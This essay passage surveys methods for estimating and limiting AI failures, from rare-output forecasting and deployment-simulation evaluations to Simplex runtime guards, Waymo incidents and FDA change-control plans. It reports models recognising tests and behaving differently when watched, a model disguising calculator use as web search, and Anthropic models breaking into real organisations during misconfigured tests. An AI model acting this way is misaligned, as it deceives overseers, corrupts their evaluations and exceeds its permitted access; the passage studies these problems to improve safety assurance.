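A developer could get almost any value of λ by choosing how to define a kind. λ is 100% if any difference between two images makes them different kinds, and zero if "driving" is a single kind. A broad definition, such as "freeway construction" in Waymo's case, only moves the danger from λ into p. A kind should be narrow enough that the system behaves much the same throughout it.

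Developers can avoid part of this problem by counting kinds of failure instead of kinds of situation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next task produces a failure unlike any seen so far. The developer may count a failure as new if no existing fix would prevent it. Counting failures gives a lower figure than λ because it leaves out unfamiliar tasks that the system handles correctly.

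The new bound also stays valid however often the developer checks it, because it uses a betting argument like the one behind sequential monitoring. An ordinary Good–Turing bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the new bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even than one meant for a single check.

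The method still needs independent tasks from the distribution the system will encounter in use, or from one with a known relation to it. Counting a repaired failure as harmless also assumes that the repair caused no new failures, and Waymo's school-bus fault gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### CUBICS

The bounds so far use a single failure rate p for all known conditions. *CUBICS* replaces it with a separate rate for each situation, so that an estimate can follow changes in how often the situations occur. Engineers first choose a few dimensions of context. With rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, there are eight situations. For each one, the method counts a component's successes r and failures s while the system runs, ideally in "shadow mode", where the component's outputs have no effect on the car. With its standard settings, the method calculates

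$$\text{expected success rate}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The method then calculates an overall rate by weighting each situation's rate by how often that situation occurs. If it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. A failure with an 80% probability of having happened in rain counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

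In a simulation with 5,000 events and known failure rates, the estimates for all eight situations approached the true values. The researchers then tested an object detector on labelled photographs from real driving, and counted how many of the people in them it found:

| Conditions | People | Detected | Expected rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
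| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector did poorly in fog at dawn or dusk, but the overall figure doesn't reflect this. If 10% of the people a car encountered were in those conditions, the overall detection rate would fall to about 61%. The estimate for fog is rough, though, because it comes from only 22 people, several of whom may have been in the same photograph.

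When the researchers recombined the situations in their original proportions, they got the same overall rate of 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. They conclude that the pooled figure is overconfident, which is doubtful for the mix of conditions in the photographs. In ordinary sampling theory, splitting data into groups and recombining them in the same proportions leaves the margin of error unchanged, so the extra uncertainty comes from the method's rules for combining estimates. The separate rates are useful when the proportions change, because the pooled figure still describes the original mix.

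CUBICS thus assumes a constant failure rate within each situation instead of a constant mix of conditions. The researchers acknowledge that this rate can drift, and that the method gives old evidence as much weight as new. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of dimensions; ten dimensions with three values each would make 59,049. The method assumes that the list of situations is complete, which amounts to setting λ to zero. A developer could use CUBICS for the known part of the bound and estimate λ separately.

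### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Nobody can divide a chatbot's uses into eight situations, because people ask it about anything and the mix of questions changes with the news, the school year and each new feature. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss how a developer could argue that such a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They warn that good behaviour in tests may not continue if users try harder than testers to get round a model's safeguards. They also warn of "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in tests but common enough to turn up in use.

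Even if nothing else changes, a system that handles far more queries than it was tested on is likely to fail in ways that testing missed. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 test queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. Because a language model can answer the same query in many ways, they measure the probability that it gives a harmful answer to that query, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. Two queries that have never produced a harmful answer may have very different probabilities of doing so, such as one in a million and one in ten thousand.

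They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies records such as the highest flood in a century, shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution. They convert each probability p into a score and assume that, for the highest scores, the score ψ_n that one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

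$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),\qquad \psi_n\approx c+d\,\ln n$$

The estimates of c and d come from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Because ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the model would answer the worst of 100,000 queries harmfully with probability 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% of the time, although no test query came close to that rate.

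To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, mostly by measuring the probability of one harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake because they make the model look safer than it is.

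The average error was a factor of about 50, much larger than you would expect from these percentages, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. The method did better in a smaller and more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for key words. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

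The method assumes a particular shape for the tail, instead of assuming that a behaviour absent from the tests is absent from use. Ten data points are few for fitting a straight line, and the experiments extended the line by at most a factor of about a thousand, while popular chatbots receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which does not hold when attackers learn from each failed attempt.

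### Models that recognise tests

Test queries may also differ from real ones in ways that let the model recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that earlier research by the company and others found that models are often aware of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

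In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They gave the model records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

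Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 2% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.12%, while the rate in real conversations will be about 1.9%.

These rates of misbehaviour are invented, and it is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also checked the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for good behaviour. They found such remarks in 27% of tests for scheming and 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. There is also some causal evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and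 Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of such effects vary between models.

Developers can't rule out the problem by reading a model's reasoning. The same paper reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models contain enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish test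 prompts from real ones, with an area under the curve above 70%. That information may reflect little more than the format of the prompts.

### Evaluations built from real conversations

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

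They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were wrong by a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 responses would typically mean a true rate of about 7 to 15. For the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the method with simpler alternatives:

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | All kinds of misbehaviour | Kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
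|---|---|---|
| Closer than assuming the previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |
| Closer than an estimate from deliberately difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the new method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. OpenAI describes the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as pre-registered. The paper describes the timing more precisely. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but after changing the method when the model was already in use.

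The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will ask.

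However, the same grading model produced both the forecasts and the "true" rates. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two figures will still match.

This approach assumes that next month's conversations will resemble last month's, rather than that handwritten tests resemble real use. Sampling from almost the right distribution is meant to keep M, in the bounds above, close to 1. This assumption is much better for ordinary chat, but it is weakest when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, since people will then start asking for it. The sample also excluded business customers and chats with attached files.

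The method can't find very rare failures either. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce that failure about ten times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often, then correcting for the oversampling. Developers could also apply the extreme-value forecast to queries from real conversations, which would address the weakness in its source of test queries.

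AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their work depends on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses that agents get from their tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original record, the code as it was at the time, and examples of past responses. That is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to a language model, but less direct evidence that it predicts how often agents will cause harm.

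Only the developer has recent conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants agreed to share. According to OpenAI, forecasts based on WildChat for three recent models were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on the company's own data. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of how often a chatbot misbehaves. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

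## Restricting operation and falling back safely

Forecasts of rare failures are imprecise, so engineers also try to limit the harm a failure can do. They can add a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that the system switches to when it can't rely on its normal function. They can also keep the system out of conditions it handles badly, or release each change to a few users first. All of these measures reduce the service the system provides to some extent.

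### The Simplex architecture

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system computed that the plane was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue as an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple mechanism overrides an unverified controller when safety requires it. The unverified controller here was the pilot, but the mechanism works the same way for any controller, including a neural network.

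Engineers call the classic form of this design the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the plane within the limits of the simpler design.

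The switch to the simple controller has to happen while that controller can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can save. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that the decision module runs at every step. The module computes what could happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the simple one then took over. If an accident is possible, the module switches to the simple controller immediately.

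For a car approaching an obstacle at a steady speed v, with a control interval τ and a braking deceleration a, the complex controller may continue only if the distance d satisfies

$$d>v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with an interval of 0.1 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². It travels 2 metres during the interval and 25 while braking, so it must switch 27 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road it may brake at only 4 m/s² and would need 52 metres. If it still switched at 27, it would hit the obstacle at about 32 mph. Engineers could assume wet roads everywhere, but then the car would brake almost twice as early as necessary on dry ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that the success of Simplex depends on a switching rule that is safe without sacrificing too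 much performance.

If the engineers' model of the car is right, and the decision module and simple controller work, the car will avoid the obstacle however often the complex controller fails. Simplex can therefore bound harm even when nobody knows how often the learned controller fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller itself. But the guarantee covers only the accidents engineers have defined, and only if the car detects the obstacle.

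Sometimes engineers can't verify even the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The checks still depend on predicting where each aircraft will go, and pedestrians' movements are harder to predict than an F-16's.

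### Failures that also defeat the monitor

Most monitors of learned components, including the detectors described earlier, miss some failures. Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the system fails undetected once in 100,000 uses.

Now suppose that 10% of the component's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as fog that blinds a camera they share. With p for the component's failure rate, β for the share of failures with a common cause, and m for the monitor's miss rate on the others, the rate of undetected failures is

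$$R=p\,[\beta+(1-\beta)m]=0.001\times(0.1+0.9\times0.01)=0.000109$$

or about 1 in 9,200, eleven times the independent figure. If engineers made the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures, the rate would improve only to about 1 in 9,900. Halving the share with a common cause would improve it to about 1 in 16,800.

The fallback can fail too. If it fails 1% of the times the system needs it, the harmful failure rate in the independent case doubles to about 1 in 50,000.

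The formula also shows why such a monitor is little help if p is completely unknown, because in the worst case p is 1 and the system fails undetected in 10.9% of uses. Hobbs and colleagues likewise regard runtime assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it.

A backup identical to the main system shares its faults. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the backup differently, for example with other sensors and another algorithm. This reduces β but rarely brings it to zero, because some cases are hard for every design. Some tumours, for example, are hard for both doctors and software to see.

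### How little to trust the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting learned components as little as possible. Strong assurance requires engineers to understand how a critical component works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore surround a learned component with simpler guards, so that the safety of the whole system depends only on weak assumptions about that component. A guard may use some AI if a simpler guard checks it, and the last guard should be conventional software. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters try to assure the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning and testing.

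A guard also has to perceive the world, which can be difficult. The F-16's rescue system needed to know where the ground was, but a car's guard needs to know where pedestrians are, and they move. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards for many systems need AI to perceive their surroundings, and conclude that both perspectives are necessary.

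Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a partial substitute. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a conventional algorithm that engineers can analyse. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it will detect anything half a metre high up to 30 metres away. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 34 mph, so engineers can guarantee that it avoids such obstacles at lower speeds.

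This guard can establish that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and in the original design it could only respond with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues make the guard less disruptive. When the learned planner proposes an unsafe plan, the guard sends back the limits that the plan broke and checks a revised plan. It overrides the planner only if the revised plan is also unsafe. The new design also lets the guard use the learned lane detector, if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's results. But two functions that meet this condition can still share a sensor, so one dirty sensor could affect both.

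Even the improved guard would not have prevented most of the faults behind Waymo's recalls. A closed freeway lane may contain no obstacle for the guard to detect, and the guard can't detect whether a school bus has its red lights on.

Language tasks are harder still to guard. A simple rule can stop an AI agent from spending more than $100 or deleting files, but no simple rule can recognise dangerous medical advice. The guard for that is usually another language model, which may fail in the same cases as the first. The dependability argument is therefore strongest where a simple sensor or rule can check for the harm. Elsewhere, engineers can still apply it by restricting what the system can do, for instance by giving an agent no access to payments.

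### Layered guarantees for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single filter can make an agent safe, because the information needed to check it becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot with instructions to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and leave resting residents undisturbed:

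| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water |
| Operational | After the robot has assessed its surroundings | Whether conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD), and how much autonomy they permit | Blocks the visit to Room 15 during a clinical procedure |
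| Functional | Continuously, while the robot acts | Whether its movements stay within safe limits | Keeps its speed down in a dim corridor |

If conditions are outside the ODD, the robot restricts its plan or a person takes over. Each layer comes with a probability that it does its job, given that the layers before it did theirs. The probability that all three succeed is

$$P(\text{safe})=P(U)\,P(O\mid U)\,P(F\mid U,O)$$

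With 99% for each, this is about 97%. If developers know only each layer's overall success rate, they can still get a lower bound by subtracting the failure rates from 1, which gives 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 97%.

Each of these layers checks something different, so they do not back each other up as a monitor backs up a component, and a failure in any one can make the robot unsafe. To reach an overall rate of 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, each layer could fail only about once in 300,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 900,000 independent trials per layer without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that records of agents at work are not independent trials. They also have not solved how to keep the guarantees valid under drift or how to extend them to several agents.

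The paper presents an argument and a sketch, not a tested system. It cites a benchmark in which none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60%, but acknowledges that these failures could have other causes. The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is also weaker than it sounds, because by the paper's own reasoning a single component could carry out all three checks at the right times.

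The distinction between the layers is still useful. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests, their plans matched what the testers had asked for, so comparing the plans with the request would not have revealed the problem. An operational check would have tested whether the targets really were practice machines, but it would have helped only if it had evidence beyond the testers' own description.

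### Keeping a system out of difficult conditions

A developer can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD). If heavy rain occurs on 2% of a fleet's trips but accounts for 40% of its failures, cancelling those trips lowers the fleet's failure rate per trip by about 39%. In practice, the cancellations depend on forecasts. If the warnings cover all the heavy rain but only one in five trips with a warning meets it, the developer has to cancel 10% of all trips.

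After the flooded-road incident in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo narrowed its ODD and suspended service in the city. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reported that the suspension was still in place after the recall in May.

People who can't get a robotaxi still travel, often in a car with a human driver. If Waymo's lower injury rate also applies to the cancelled trips, an unnecessary suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts has to rely on its clinicians alone. At Michigan that probably did little harm, because the model rarely found a case that clinicians were not already treating.

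An operator needs evidence that the danger has gone before lifting a restriction. Waymo resumed freeway driving in June 2026 after a software fix, but its cars drove into closed lanes again that autumn.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a small part of the fleet first. Waymo told IBTimes UK that it provides over half a million trips a week. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips. If every car gets the update at once, the fault will occur about 100 times in two weeks. If 1% of cars get it in the first week and 10% in the second, the fault will occur about five or six times. The chance that it occurs at least once is 39% in the first week and over 99% by the end of the second.

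The delay does harm when the update is good. If the update removes a fault of the same frequency, the same schedule allows about 95 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. A repair for a known danger should therefore usually go out faster than a new feature.

Staging also works only if the fault occurs during the early stages and someone notices it. Waymo first released the update behind its school-bus recall more than a month before the first case it later identified. Vehicles in a July trial would have encountered hardly any school buses.

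If a fault appears after an update, developers can go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Doing so removes the update's improvements and brings back any faults it fixed. The evidence for the old version may also be out of date. For example, if a hospital restores last year's sepsis model, its current patients may differ from those the model was tested on.

### The San Francisco power outage

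Restrictions and fallbacks that are safe for one car can fail when a whole fleet needs them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stayed stopped at dark traffic lights, while others stopped in the middle of the intersection and forced drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

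Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but the same rule can fail for a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, and each request takes one minute of staff time. If the cars need help independently, about ten need it at any moment, and 20 staff are enough more than 99% of the time. If an outage makes a third of the cars ask at once, the last one waits about 17 minutes. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block others, which may then need help too.

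The outage was a common cause, like the fog in the earlier example, but it overwhelmed the fallback instead of blinding the monitor. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and warned that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to engineers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Here the boundary should have included the other cars, the staff who answered their requests and the streets they shared.

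Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It had resumed normal service by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Returning cars in waves is a fallback for a whole fleet because it accounts for how many are moving at once. A company could prepare by simulating the loss of every traffic light in a district and counting how many cars would be waiting for help.

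Waymo calls the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights the main causes of the gridlock. It doesn't disclose how many requests its cars sent to remote staff, how long the cars waited or how many got stuck, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars contributed. It responded with a software update that tells cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. The change may still be worthwhile, since remote staff make mistakes too, as the school-bus case in Austin showed. But it requires new evidence that the cars cross safely without help.

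### Updates and predetermined change control plans

Any update can break something that used to work. Runtime assurance offers some protection, because engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again each time they change the controller it oversees. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and updating control systems while they were running. The protection is weaker if the monitor reads a neural network's internal values, because retraining the network changes those values and engineers have to test the monitor again.

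US medical device manufacturers must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for AI that they retrain often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes how manufacturers can submit a plan to get specific changes authorised in advance. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

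One of the FDA's examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's. If the original catches 90% of cases and the margin is 3 percentage points, the manufacturer must show that the new version catches more than 87%. If the new version's true sensitivity is still 90%, a test on about 620 unstable patients has an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 87%, at the 5% significance level. If the new version misses the target, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. If the new version turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan didn't include it.

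The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within 3 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

Repeated retraining and testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the model 20 times, and each version catches only 87% of cases. If each version has a 5% chance of passing a test on a new set of patients, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If every test uses the same patients, developers gradually learn what works on those patients. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data.

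The guidance isn't binding, and it mentions plans for rolling back updates only in a list of examples. An authorised plan has more force, because a manufacturer that departs from it will often need a new submission and may face legal action if it sells the changed device without one.

These plans limit what manufacturers change, but patients and hospitals can still change. A plan can make drift a trigger for retraining, but someone has to detect the drift first. Its tests can also catch problems only in the functions that somebody thought to include. The FDA wants manufacturers to check functions that an update might affect by accident, as well as those it is meant to improve. For Waymo's update to how its cars predict other road users' movements, those checks would have had to include waiting behind a stopped school bus.
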